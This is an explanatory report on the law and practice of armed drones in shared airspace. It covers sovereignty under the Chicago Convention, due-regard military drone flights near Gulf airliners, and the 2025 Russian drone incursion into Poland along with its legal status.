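# Autonomous Armed Drones in Shared International Airspace: Coordination, Identification and the Risk of Escalation

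## Who controls the air, and what an autonomous armed drone is

Armed drones are aircraft that carry weapons and have no pilot on board. Some are large aircraft that a crew flies by satellite link from a ground station, while others are little more than a warhead with wings and a small engine. They share airspace with airliners and the military aircraft of several states, and sometimes cross borders, on orders or by accident. How the state on the other side may respond depends on where the drone is, how the law classifies it, and how much people on the ground can find out in time.

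A country rarely has much time to decide how to respond to an unidentified aircraft approaching its coast. Suppose a coastal radar operator detects a small, slow aircraft 20 nautical miles (37 km) out to sea and heading for land. Nobody has filed a flight plan for it, and nobody answers on the radio. At 100 knots, roughly the speed of the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, it will enter the country's airspace in about five minutes and reach the coast seven minutes later. It may be a private plane with a broken radio or a weapon that has strayed from a war between other countries. The duty officer has about twelve minutes to decide what to do, and the officer's legal powers change when the aircraft enters the country's airspace.

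### Where a state's airspace ends

European governments first quarrelled over this boundary because of balloons. *Legal perspectives on the cross-border operations of unmanned aircraft systems* (Fiallos Pazmino, 2019) recounts that between April and November 1908 at least ten German balloons came down in France, carrying more than twenty-five aviators, most of them German officers. France called a conference in Paris in 1910, partly to head off a confrontation. The delegates produced no treaty, but by 1914 states were protesting against intrusions and using force to stop them. The Paris Convention of 1919 put into writing the sovereignty over the air that governments had been enforcing for years.

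The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* of 1944, which 193 states have ratified, sets the present rules. Article 1 recognises each state's sovereignty over the air above its territory as "complete and exclusive". Article 2 defines territory as a state's land and the territorial waters next to it. The convention does not specify the width of those waters, but under the law of the sea a state may claim up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from its coast. The air above the land and territorial waters is territorial airspace, and everything beyond is international airspace.

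The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that the Convention created, restated the principle on 1 December 2025. According to ICAO's statement, sovereignty allows a state to designate routes and to restrict or prohibit flight over parts of its territory, and requires it to publish timely warnings of hazards. Any state may also warn its own airlines about the risks of flying over or near another country, but such a warning does not close that country's airspace.

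Aircraft of all states may fly through international airspace without permission, a right known as freedom of overflight. Stewart (2021), in *Freedom of overflight*, traces it to the freedom of the seas. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea applies it to the high seas and to the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and in which the coastal state controls fishing and minerals. About 15 per cent of states, including the United States, Turkey and Israel, have not joined the treaty, but the freedom binds them as customary law. It covers civil and military aircraft, as well as military exercises if the state holding them has regard for other users.

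Stewart counts about twenty governments that dispute that last point, including those of China, India and Iran. They claim a right to regulate or prohibit foreign military activity in their economic zones. Stewart finds no basis for this in the treaty so long as the activity is peaceful and does not interfere with the coastal state's economic rights. In 2001 China intercepted an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft on this ground. A Chinese fighter collided with it and the Chinese pilot died, although both aircraft had crews who knew where they were.

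Foreign ships may pass through territorial waters if their passage is innocent. The International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, ISMLLW (2024), points out in a presentation that aircraft have no such right. A military drone that enters any part of the airspace above the 12-mile strip without permission is therefore trespassing. The main exception is straits used for international navigation. Aircraft may fly through them without permission, as long as they keep moving and do nothing unrelated to the transit, and this right continues during armed conflict.

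### Boundaries that carry no sovereignty

Aeronautical charts show two other kinds of line that are easily mistaken for borders. One marks the edge of a flight information region, a block of air in which one state provides air traffic services, including at a minimum information for pilots and alerts to rescuers. These regions mostly follow national borders over land. Over the sea, states divide them by regional agreements that ICAO's Council approves, and a single region may extend far over international waters. Stewart quotes ICAO's caution that such approval "does not imply recognition of sovereignty of that State over the airspace concerned".

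The difference mattered in June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates banned Qatari aircraft. Qatar's entire territory then lay inside Bahrain's flight information region. For a short time the ban extended into international airspace, and Stewart considers that part of it a clear violation of the freedom of overflight. Running a flight information region allows a state to manage traffic there but not to expel anyone. A foreign military aircraft therefore does nothing unlawful merely by entering a country's flight information region. Even so, Maluf-Mas (2025) observes that tension over military and reconnaissance flights in these regions has been growing, and attributes this to the exemption of military aircraft from the civil rules and to the variety of regulations that states have written for them instead.

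Air defence identification zones have a weaker legal basis. In these zones, a state demands that aircraft identify themselves in ways that go beyond what air traffic control requires. The United States declared the first in 1950. It extended up to 400 miles from the coast, about as far as an aircraft of the time could fly in an hour. About thirty states have declared a zone at some point. The United States and China both require aircraft in their zones to file a flight plan and maintain two-way radio contact. The United States also requires a working transponder, a device that replies to radar signals, while China requires this only of aircraft that carry one.

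No treaty provides for these zones. Stewart reviews the usual justifications and cites the air lawyer Peter Haanappel, who places the zones "on the margin of unilateral illegality". The best argument for them is that a state may set conditions for entering its territory, so it may ask approaching aircraft to identify themselves early. That argument does not cover aircraft that are only passing by. The United States accepts this limit, at least officially. China, which announced a zone over the East China Sea in 2013, applies its rules to all aircraft there. It warned of "defensive emergency measures" against aircraft that do not cooperate, but had not used them by the time Stewart wrote.

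The United States instructs its military aircraft not to identify themselves in foreign air defense identification zones that they are only crossing. Yet when Russian military aircraft flew through the zone off Alaska in March 2020, North American fighters escorted them for the whole four hours. Stewart argues that a coastal state has the same powers against an aircraft in international airspace whether or not it has declared a zone there. A zone may therefore give the state some warning, but it adds no right to shoot. An aircraft's failure to identify itself is also not good evidence of hostile intent, since at least one large air force stays silent in such zones as a matter of policy.

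### Which rules bind a military drone

Under Article 3, the Chicago Convention applies to civil aircraft but not to state aircraft, which are those used in military, customs and police services. An aircraft's class depends on its use. Registration and ownership count only as evidence of use, as Stewart explains, so a cheap commercial drone becomes a state aircraft when an army flies it on operations. The drafters knew that their wording was vague, but governments seem content with it. When ICAO asked its members in 2016, only eight of the fifty-five that replied reported any concern.

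The drafters excluded state aircraft but still placed two duties on the governments that fly them. Article 3(c) forbids a state aircraft to fly over another state's territory without authorisation. Governments grant this through diplomatic clearances, usually one flight at a time. A military aircraft going from Romania to Spain needs a separate clearance from each state on the way unless a standing arrangement covers it. Applicants may have to state whether there are weapons on board. Article 3(d) requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue regulations for their own state aircraft.

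Article 8 of the Chicago Convention governs pilotless aircraft. No aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" may fly pilotless over another state without special authorisation, and each state must ensure that such flights, in regions open to civil aircraft, are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft". States first agreed on a version of the article's opening sentence in a 1929 protocol, after armed forces had begun to use pilotless machines, and the Indian delegation proposed the present text at the Chicago conference. Remotely controlled and uncontrolled aircraft had both existed since the First World War, so ICAO reasons that "without a pilot" means without a pilot on board, which brings remotely controlled aircraft under the article.

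Article 8 binds only civil drones, because Article 3(a) excludes state aircraft, including military drones, from the Convention. Stewart argues that this makes little difference, since Article 3(c) also requires military drones to have permission and Article 3(d) imposes a similar duty of care. Stewart is surely right about permission, because an armed drone over foreign territory needs the consent of the state below under either article. The safety duties are less alike. Article 8 sets a demanding standard, that the flight itself be controlled so as to remove danger, while Article 3(d) requires due regard for safety when a state writes its regulations. A government could issue regulations that address the safety of airliners and still send a drone uncomfortably close to one, and each air force decides for itself what due regard means in practice.

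Over the open sea, Article 12 requires civil aircraft to follow the Rules of the Air that ICAO adopts, and no state may exempt its airlines. State aircraft are not bound by those rules. An airliner and a military drone may therefore be following different rules when they meet in shared airspace, meaning any airspace that several states' aircraft, or military and civil aircraft, use at the same time. Article 3 *bis*, added later, protects civil aircraft in flight from weapons, but no equivalent provision protects a military drone.

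### Four degrees of autonomy

"Autonomous" means different things in civil aviation and in debates about weapons. Fiallos Pazmino cites an air traffic concept, endorsed by an ICAO conference in 2003, that counts an aircraft as pilotless whether it is under full remote control or "programmed and fully autonomous". In this sense, an autonomous aircraft is one that nobody is steering. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, a definition close to the Pentagon's. A drone can be fully autonomous in the aviation sense without selecting its own targets. Most of the armed drones that have strayed across borders in recent years were of this kind.

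People control both the flight and the weapons of a remotely piloted drone, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper. A pilot and a sensor operator sit in a ground station, sometimes on another continent, watch the drone's video over a satellite link and decide when to fire. If the link drops, the aircraft follows a route the crew loaded beforehand, so even a Reaper may fly for a while with nobody steering it.

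The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. Russia builds this Iranian design in large numbers under the name Geran-2. In its standard form, the launch crew enters a route and the coordinates of a fixed point, and the drone flies itself there by satellite navigation, with motion sensors to help when the signal fails. It cannot detect what is there when it arrives. Its dependence on satellites exposes it to jamming, which drowns out the navigation signals, and to spoofing, which replaces them with false ones. Either can send it into a country that its owner never meant to attack.

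The Switchblade 600 is an American munition that circles while its operator looks for a target. The operator chooses the target, such as a vehicle, by marking it in the video. Software takes over only for the final dive, when it tracks the target and steers the munition towards it, and the operator can still call off the attack.

A weapon can select its own targets without any recent artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, is an example. Its crew sends it to an area, where it circles and searches for the transmissions of air defence radars. When it detects a signal that matches its stored list, it dives on the source without human approval. People decide the place, the time and the contents of the list, but not the individual target. A new drone, by contrast, may use a good deal of AI for navigation and leave every choice of target to its operator.

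The practical difference for the officer on the coast is whether anyone can still turn the aircraft round. A call to the right headquarters might reach a Reaper's crew, but nobody can recall a standard Shahed flying its set route. The usual interception signals, such as a fighter rocking its wings, don't work on a Shahed either, because they require a pilot on board to see them. Civil regulators have found the same difficulty, and an ICAO study group concluded that uncrewed aircraft could mix safely with crewed traffic only if they were under some degree of remote control. According to Stewart, ICAO's detailed work has concentrated on remotely controlled aircraft.

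### How an aircraft is seen and named

Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. This gives an aircraft's position and, over several sweeps, its course and speed. It works without the aircraft's cooperation but does not identify it. It also needs a clear line of sight, so the curve of the earth limits its range. An aircraft rises above the radar's horizon at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.12 × (√*a* + √*h*), where *a* is the height of the antenna and *h* the height of the aircraft, both in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres, an aircraft at 3,000 metres comes into view about 240 km away. A drone flying 20 metres above the sea appears at 37 km and, at 100 knots, would reach the radar in twelve minutes, the same time the officer had at the start. Even then the echo may be faint, and operators often set their radars to discard slow objects to keep birds and road traffic from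 filling the screen.

An aircraft can be identified by the signals it sends or by sight. A transponder answers a ground station's query with a code and an altitude, which works well for airliners but not for a drone that has no transponder or has it switched off. Armed forces use a coded version called identification friend or foe (IFF). The right reply marks an aircraft as friendly, but the absence of a reply does not prove it hostile. The other method is to send a pilot to look for markings and weapons. Stewart notes that international law neither forbids intercepting a state aircraft in international airspace nor sets out how to do it. Interception is also awkward in practice, because a fast jet cannot comfortably fly beside an aircraft moving at 100 knots, and its pilot may see very little at night or in cloud.

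The answers to three questions show how these limits of law and equipment affected the people involved in any particular incident. First, who knew the aircraft was there, and did they learn it from a flight plan, from radar or from hearing it crash? Second, who could tell what it was, and by which of these means? Third, after a mistake, could someone still recall the drone or hold fire, and did the governments concerned have anyone to telephone?

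## Military drones among airliners over the Gulf

In a February 2021 paper, *Due Regard Operations, Awareness and Associated Regulations*, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) complained to ICAO's planning and safety groups for the Middle East about military aircraft flying among airliners over the Gulf. A large part of the western side of the UAE's flight information region lies over international waters, where military aircraft often fly "due regard", leaving civil traffic procedures and taking responsibility themselves for keeping clear of airliners. The UAE reported many such flights in the sectors where controllers line up arrivals for several major airports, and said drones' share of them had grown significantly.

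The UAE gave no counts, named no country or type of aircraft, and did not say whether any of the drones were armed. It described operators on the ground, far from their aircraft, which suggests that the drones were remotely piloted. Nothing in its account suggests that the drones selected targets themselves.

Most of the due-regard flights used transponders and talked to Emirati controllers. The UAE was worried about the occasional aircraft on and around the arrival routes that did neither. Controllers are supposed to keep airliners apart from other traffic in that airspace. Some of these aircraft flew at little more than 50 knots, which fits a drone, although a helicopter can fly that slowly too. Nobody had filed a flight plan for them, and only primary radar detected them, sometimes from a single site at the edge of its coverage, so the echo came and went. Controllers assumed that they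 were military aircraft flying with due regard.

### Five nautical miles in a minute

An airliner descending at 250 knots and a drone flying straight towards it at 50 knots approach each other at 300 knots, or 5 nautical miles (9 km) a minute. Controllers using radar commonly keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, so if the drone's echo disappears for one minute, the two aircraft could close that whole distance before it reappears. The drone is so slow that even if it turned away at right angles when they were 5 nautical miles apart, it would be only one nautical mile from the airliner's track when the airliner passed. If the airline pilots first saw the drone one nautical mile ahead, they would have twelve seconds to avoid a collision.

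Airliners carry a collision avoidance system in case air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend if one comes too close. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

Civil flights on the other side of the Gulf received collision warnings in two incidents. Iran reported in *Operation of State Aircraft Under Due Regard over the High Seas* (2023) that in December 2019 a flight climbing through 21,000 feet received a warning because a state aircraft unknown to the controllers had changed course and crossed its path. In February 2021, the month of the UAE's complaint, an Iranian controller noticed unknown traffic on radar and stopped another flight's climb at 22,000 feet. The pilot reported a collision warning and said the other aircraft looked like a drone. Both intruders were probably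 transmitting, since the warning system depends on transponder replies and would not have detected aircraft that sent none, like those that worried the UAE.

### Why no rule forbids these flights

Freedom of overflight covers these military flights. The UAE acknowledged that nothing stops a government from sending a drone through dense controlled airspace without notice, transponder or radio contact, and outside reliable radar coverage. An ICAO manual recommends that military planners learn the civil routes, types of traffic and restrictions in the area they intend to use, but this is only guidance. The term "due-regard flight" also has no agreed international definition.

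It is safer to call these flights unregulated than lawful, because no authority checks whether they show due regard for airliners. A government that sent a drone blindly across an arrival route would struggle to prove it had shown any such regard, and the UAE suggested that silent flights might fall outside due regard altogether.

The UAE argued that drones had changed what this freedom meant in practice. When every military aircraft had a crew, its pilots looked out for other traffic, usually listened to the local radio frequency, and risked dying in a collision. Civil aviation also relies on pilots' eyes. Marshall explains in *International Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Operations in Offshore and International Airspace* that in visual conditions pilots remain responsible for avoiding collisions whatever flight plan they have filed, a principle called see-and-avoid. A drone's operator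 cannot scan the sky this way, and controllers may be unable to reach the operator through the drone unless it carries equipment to relay radio calls.

The lack of a pilot on board to see other aircraft is a stronger argument than the crew's lack of personal risk, because even the most careful operator cannot avoid an airliner without a way to detect it. The UAE offered no evidence that drone crews fly less carefully because they are safe on the ground, and an air force still has reason to avoid losing an expensive aircraft.

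The UAE wanted operators to notify controllers in advance and identify the aircraft, use a transponder that reports altitude, and stay in direct radio contact. It also proposed that they study local traffic patterns and, where practicable, avoid the busiest areas and heights. It insisted that it was not challenging anyone's right to fly. Its formal request was much milder, inviting the meeting only to discuss the problem further and encourage cooperation between civil and military authorities.

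### What the United States requires of its own aircraft

The United States sets conditions for its due-regard flights in Department of Defense Instruction 4540.01, *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015). Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon reissued the instruction after an American surveillance aircraft flew over China's artificial islands in the South China Sea.

American military aircraft must follow ICAO procedures when practical and compatible with the mission. Exceptions include classified and politically sensitive missions, aircraft carrier operations and some training. On these flights, the commander must meet at least one of several conditions for staying clear of other aircraft, some of which differ for drones.

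A crewed aircraft can qualify by flying in good visibility. For a drone, the commander, or an observer in contact with the commander, must also watch the air around it continuously and by direct line of sight. The observer may use binoculars or a periscope, but a picture from the drone's own camera does not appear to be enough. A ship's crew could keep this watch for a small drone flying nearby, but someone would have to follow a Reaper a hundred miles away in another aircraft. The Pentagon also allows short flights in poor visibility, but for drones only where someone is already keeping this kind of watch.

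A large drone can more practically rely on surveillance from elsewhere. Under the American condition, it may fly if a ground station, ship or aircraft continuously monitors the air around it and stays in communication with its commander. The radar need not detect the drone itself, which may be too small, as long as the people watching know where it is. Over the Gulf, a warship or radar aircraft could do this instead of the civil control centre. A drone that fully met the condition could therefore still appear to an Emirati controller as an unexplained echo, indistinguishable from a drone that nobody was watching.

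The remaining option is to use onboard equipment. A crewed aircraft may rely on its own radar, and a drone may rely on a system that its military department has certified as able to keep it apart from other aircraft. Commanders may also ask the Pentagon's policy chief to approve an alternative.

None of these conditions requires a transponder, advance notice to civil controllers or radio contact with them, the three things the UAE wanted most. The Pentagon does tell commanders to avoid dense traffic when possible and to choose areas that do not interfere with established air routes. If a slow drone on an arrival route was American, its flight would be hard to reconcile with that instruction. Nobody controls a standard Shahed after launch, so it could not meet any of the conditions on a long flight.

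### Detect-and-avoid equipment

Engineers call the onboard option detect-and-avoid. Receivers pick up the transponder replies and position broadcasts of other aircraft, and radar or cameras can search for aircraft that transmit nothing. A computer combines this data into a track for each aircraft and predicts when and how close it will come. It then warns the remote pilot and suggests a turn or a change of height. Some systems can also make the manoeuvre without the pilot, which is useful if the satellite link is slow or has failed. The drone is then briefly flying autonomously, but the detect-and-avoid equipment is not used to choose targets.

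A slow drone needs early warning of other aircraft. At 50 knots, it takes 3.6 minutes to move 3 nautical miles sideways, and an airliner at 250 knots covers 15 in that time. Changing height may be quicker. The drone's sensors must also cover the air behind it, since almost any other aircraft can overtake it.

Airliners transmit continuously, so a drone can detect them with a receiver without revealing its own position. This makes detect-and-avoid attractive to armed forces that want to stay hidden. It helps air traffic controllers less, because they still see either an unidentified echo or nothing and have to guess where the drone will go next. Two drones that are not transmitting could detect each other only by radar or camera.

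ICAO's civil standards for remotely piloted aircraft, due to apply from late 2026, will not fill the gap, because they are made under the Chicago Convention and so do not bind military aircraft. The same limit applies to an existing rule, cited by Iran, that nobody may fly a remotely piloted aircraft over the high seas without first coordinating with the air traffic authority. ICAO's *CMC/FUA Implementation* (2023), a secretariat paper on civil-military cooperation, cites an ICAO Assembly resolution that goes a little further. Under the resolution, governments' own regulations should ensure that their state aircraft do not compromise civil traffic over the high seas and that they follow the civil Rules of the Air "to the extent practicable", which each government judges for itself.

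A government can impose strict rules on its own drones. The UAE Ministry of Defence's *UAEMAR UAS* (2024) requires drones in its "certified" category to have an approved design and a qualified remote pilot, and to follow the armed forces' rules of the air. But these rules do not bind the foreign drones that the UAE complained about.

### Binding rules or free overflight

Maluf-Mas argues that ICAO should adopt a single definition of "due regard" and require transponders, contact with controllers and minimum distances near disputed airspace. This makes practical sense because controllers cannot steer airliners around an aircraft whose position they do not know. The UAE also says most military operators in its region already cooperate, so a binding rule would change little for them and mainly affect the few flights that cause the most trouble.

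The United States opposes such rules on the grounds of freedom of overflight. The Department of Defense accepts that coastal states manage civil traffic in international airspace, but not that their rules bind military aircraft. It also fears that unchallenged claims will become accepted limits, so it orders its crews not to comply with demands it considers excessive. Secrecy is another concern, because a transponder can reveal an aircraft's position to anyone with a suitable receiver.

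A dispute with Russia shows why the Pentagon worries. In March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American Reaper over the Black Sea, and the drone then crashed. According to Maluf-Mas, Russia objected that the drone had been flying without its transponder in an area Russia had designated for its war in Ukraine. The United States replied that the Reaper was in international airspace and had every right to be there. A state can thus use a duty to identify, which the UAE presented as a safety measure, to argue for keeping foreign aircraft out.

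The UAE tried to avoid this by asking for notice rather than a right of refusal. The two are easy to separate in law, but receiving notice of every military flight would also give a coastal state useful intelligence. Any regional rule would also have to apply on both sides of the Gulf, and the United States is unlikely to agree to announce its drone flights to controllers in Tehran. A duty limited to busy arrival routes would require armed forces to disclose less and would protect the airliners most at risk.

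ICAO cannot require state aircraft to carry transponders by issuing another standard. Governments would have to agree to amend the Convention or to write the same minimum requirements into their own military regulations.

ICAO's *UASs* (2022), another secretariat paper, also raises a technical objection, warning that large numbers of drones broadcasting their positions could congest the frequency that air traffic surveillance and collision avoidance systems use. The problem comes mainly from small civil drones. The secretariat accepted that a drone flying in controlled airspace or close to crewed aircraft might need standard equipment, and the drones over the Gulf fly in those conditions.

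### What the region has done since

The 2021 meeting asked a working group to check whether ICAO's manual on civil-military cooperation dealt adequately with due-regard flights, and to draft extra guidance by the end of September if it did not. A year later the region's states instructed the group to write procedures specific to the Middle East. By May 2023 ICAO's secretariat was proposing to treat the existing manual as sufficient for the time being and hold a seminar to raise awareness. A separate group on drones had made no progress by February 2022, which ICAO attributed to the pandemic and other priorities.

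At the May 2023 meeting, Iran made a similar complaint to the UAE's. It said "uncountable numbers" of drones flew over the high seas in Tehran's flight information region without coordination, and that foreign states ignored even their own regulations there. It wanted ICAO's Council to form a task force. Iran and the UAE are not close partners, so their agreement is some evidence that the problem was real, although both had political reasons to want foreign military aircraft under closer control.

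On 28 February 2026, war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel. Daily flights in ICAO's Middle East region fell from about 5,100 to 1,677, according to ICAO's *Report of the Twenty-Third Meeting of the Middle East Air Navigation Planning* (2026), and had recovered only to about 3,700 by the end of May. States exchanged operational data through a regional contingency team, and at the peak of the crisis controllers in Cairo handled more than twice their normal traffic. These measures moved airliners away from the danger but did not make it easier to share the air with drones. In war, American commanders may suspend the due-regard conditions, although they must still minimise hazards to non-hostile traffic as far as military necessity allows.

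On 31 March ICAO's Council condemned Iran for violating the airspace of seven Arab states and using drones against civilian infrastructure. ICAO (2026) based its finding of a violation on Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, which protects sovereign airspace. The Arab Civil Aviation Organization (ACAO) reported that the Council also cited Article 3(c), which bars state aircraft from flying over foreign territory without permission. Neither article applies over international waters, where the UAE's original problem arose.

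The UAE's General Civil Aviation Authority was able to suspend commercial and recreational drone flights in the country's airspace at once, along with light sport aircraft and balloons, through its *Safety Decision 2026-03* (2026). But no Emirati regulator has comparable power over a foreign military drone 30 nautical miles offshore.

ATC News' *ICAO statement on the safety and security of international civil aviation* reports that ICAO has begun to update its manual on military activities that endanger civil aircraft, which the UAE quoted in 2021. The region's states met again in Cairo in June 2026, without Iran. ICAO listed mid-air collision among the region's five main operational safety risks, but none of the titles of the meeting's fifty-one conclusions and decisions mentions due regard.

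## Russian drones over Poland and Romania, 2025–2026

A Russian drone is in Poland or Romania unlawfully as soon as it crosses the border without permission, whereas no rule forbade the drones that worried controllers over the Gulf from flying where they did. The harder questions for both governments were whether Russia had sent the drone on purpose and whether to fire at it, which they had minutes to decide.

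### The night of 9–10 September 2025

The first drones entered Poland at about 11.30 p.m. on 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied forces responded to them for the next seven hours. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that most of the drones came from Belarus (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*).

Although Belarus is Russia's ally, it warned Poland and Lithuania that the drones were approaching. Belarus's chief of general staff, General Pavel Muraveiko, said that electronic jamming had put the drones out of control and that Belarus had shot some down itself. Poland called the information useful.

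Poland sent up F-16 fighters and helicopters, joined by Dutch F-35s. An Italian early-warning aircraft searched for the drones, a Belgian tanker refuelled the F-35s, and German Patriot air defence batteries tracked the drones. Poland closed the airspace over both Warsaw airports and those at Lublin and Rzeszów. During the operation, the military's Operational Command urged people to stay at home and named three eastern provinces as most at risk, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland confirms drone incursion during Russian attack on Ukraine* (2025).

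The pilots fired at only some of the drones. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *More than 10 Russian drones cross into Poland during Ukraine strike*, the command said its commander had decided to neutralise those that could pose a threat. The fighters shot down up to four, most of them with Dutch missiles, and made the last interception at 6.45 a.m. This was the first time since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that a NATO country had shot down Russian aircraft in its own airspace.

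Investigators later identified Gerberas, light plywood and foam decoys that Russia launches alongside its attack drones to make Ukraine waste missiles. A Gerbera normally flies a route that its crew loads before launch. No public evidence suggests that any of these drones selected a target.

### The house in Wyryki-Wola

Three drones were flying near Wyryki-Wola, a village in eastern Poland, when the operational commander ordered them destroyed. Polish and Dutch fighters fired three missiles in the area, and one hit the roof of a retired couple's house. The warhead exploded and damaged two cars and buildings belonging to three families, but nobody was hurt.

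Poland took a year to establish publicly whose missile it was. Officials first blamed a Russian drone. On 12 September, Deputy Foreign Minister Marcin Bosacki showed a photograph of the house at the United Nations as evidence that Russian drones had targeted Polish homes. A few days later, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a Polish F-16 had fired the missile, an AIM-120 that lost its guidance and failed to explode. Meduza (2025) relayed this account, which many people still repeat.

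It was right that the missile was NATO's but wrong about the aircraft, the missile type and the explosion. In September 2026 prosecutors in Lublin announced that a Dutch F-35 had fired an AIM-9X Sidewinder, whose warhead detonated against the house. wPolityce.pl's *I po sprawie! Rakieta walnęła w dom, a śledztwo umorzone* (2026) reproduces much of their statement, although the site is openly hostile to Tusk's government. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rakieta w Wyrykach, Dlaczego śledztwo zostało utajnione?* (2026), Polish officers did not know at first which country's pilot had fired, because the two kinds of fighter carry the same types of missile.

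The reason the missile went astray is still secret. The Polish news site Onet reported a technical fault shortly after launch, but the prosecutors' spokesman said only that the classified part of their decision might contain an explanation.

### Why the counts differ

The Operational Command first reported at least 19 drones on radar, according to *Wtargnięcie dronów do Polski. Śledztwo umorzono* (Bugaj, 2026). Tusk said there were 21. In October 2026 the prosecutors put the number at more than 30, with remains in 27 places across five provinces, according to *Rosyjskie drony nad Polską. Prokuratura chowa akta w szafie* (wPolityce.pl, 2026).

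The early figures came from radar and the last one from wreckage. Radar can miss small, low-flying drones, and wrecks in forests and marshes take time to find. Poland had identified 17 drones by 12 September 2025. European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026) reported that by March 2026 investigators had debris from 24 places and were still waiting for experts to confirm the number and type of drones. Around ten drones may therefore have crossed part of Poland without being included in the first official count. Wreckage is also an imperfect measure, since one drone can scatter pieces over several fields, and a wreck found months later may date from another night.

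Official accounts of whether the drones were armed have also changed. Lublin prosecutors at first called the recovered craft unarmed decoys, and Tusk said none had carried a warhead. Kraków prosecutors found no explosives in three drones that fell in Świętokrzyskie province and drew the same conclusion, Radio Kraków reported. But in November 2025 Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz said that some of the drones, including some decoys, had carried explosives, according to European Pravda's *Polish Lieutenant* (2025). The prosecutors finally concluded that most were unarmed, which is compatible with Klisz's account. A fighter pilot could hardly have told at night which drones were unarmed.

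### Deliberate or stray

Tusk insisted that the incursion was no mistake, and Poland's representative told the UN Security Council the same. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, and Justin Crump of the intelligence company Sibylline thought it was almost certainly deliberate because of its scale. Some of the drones flew nearly 300 km into Poland. UN News' *UN warns of escalation risk after large-scale Russian drone incursion into Poland* (2025) quotes the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, as saying that this was the first time several drones had gone so deep into a neighbour of Ukraine, although the UN could not verify the details. Norway's foreign minister suspected that Russia was testing NATO. A large Russian-Belarusian exercise was due to begin two days after the incursion.

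The number of drones and the distance they flew into Poland are weaker evidence of a deliberate incursion than they seem. Drones on similar routes pass through the same jamming or spoofing, so a single cause could have sent all thirty off course. A lost drone may also keep flying until its fuel runs out, which could take it deep into Poland. The launch sites are stronger evidence against an accident. The prosecutors traced the drones to mobile platforms in Russia's Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions and in occupied Ukraine. Drones from these scattered sites would have followed different routes for at least part of the way, which makes interference in a single area a less convincing explanation for all of them.

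Investigators also found Polish SIM cards in the drones. Such a card could let a drone report its position, send back pictures or perhaps receive new instructions over the mobile phone network. The Ukrainian agency UNN cited a Polish journalist who said that a document of unknown authorship, dated 2 July 2025, had already reported Polish and Lithuanian cards in Russian long-range drones. If the document is genuine, Russia was equipping drones this way more than two months before the incursion. But Polish cards can also roam on Ukrainian networks, so finding them does not prove that the drones were meant to reach Poland. Nor has anyone shown publicly that operators used the cards to steer the drones. If they did, they had some remote control that night and could have turned the drones back.

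The best evidence that the drones strayed into Poland by accident is that Belarus warned Poland about them. Russia would have had little reason to let its ally give away a surprise attack. But a test of Polish defences would not have required surprise, and Belarus had its own interest in staying out of a clash with NATO. US President Donald Trump also said the incursion could have been a mistake.

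Russia denied the accusations rather than arguing that its drones had strayed. Its chargé d'affaires in Warsaw called them groundless, and its representative told the Security Council that the drones used against Ukrainian military targets that night had a range of no more than 700 km and so could not have reached Poland. But the western edge of the Bryansk region is just over 500 km from the Polish border, so a drone with that range could have reached Poland from there. The claim also covered only the drones used against military targets, which may not have included the decoys. It is also hard to reconcile with the Belarusian account, in which Belarus warned Poland because drones were heading there.

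The prosecutors could not establish who had ordered or directed the flight, and closed the case in October 2026. They had been looking for people to charge, so closing the case did not mean they had found that the drones strayed. The best evidence would be the routes stored in the drones' flight computers, if any survived, but most of the file is classified. The public evidence makes a deliberate incursion the likelier explanation but does not prove it.

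### When an incursion becomes an armed attack

Poland's Operational Command called the incursion an "act of aggression", and Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski called it an attack. Neither description settles the incursion's legal status. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 permits self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and many unlawful acts fall short of that.

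In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from lesser uses such as frontier incidents by their "scale and effects". It also held that unauthorised American flights over Nicaragua had violated that country's sovereignty. An unauthorised flight across a border can therefore break the law without giving the neighbouring state a right to go to war. The United States rejects the Court's threshold and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

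A mistake can violate sovereignty. If Russian drones went off course over Ukraine, Russia was still responsible for where they ended up. It is less clear whether a mistake can also be an armed attack, because the International Court of Justice has never directly decided the question. In *Nicaragua*, it considered some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica but said it knew too little about their circumstances and possible motives to decide whether they were armed attacks. The mention of motives suggests that intention matters to some extent.

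*Oil Platforms* (2003) came closer. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf and claimed self-defence, partly because a missile had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker flying the American flag in Kuwaiti waters. The Court held that the United States had to prove an armed attack by Iran and had failed. It added that if the missile was fired from where the United States said, it was too far away to have been aimed at that ship, and Iran could only have set it to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. The Court also looked for evidence that whoever laid the mines in the case had specifically intended to harm American ships.

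Some lawyers conclude that an armed attack requires intent to strike the victim state. Others think these remarks apply only to the evidence in that case, since a state could otherwise excuse almost any strike by blaming its navigation equipment. Requiring intent fits a stray drone awkwardly, because the explosion does the same harm to people in a block of flats whether the crew targeted the building or a spoofed signal sent the drone there.

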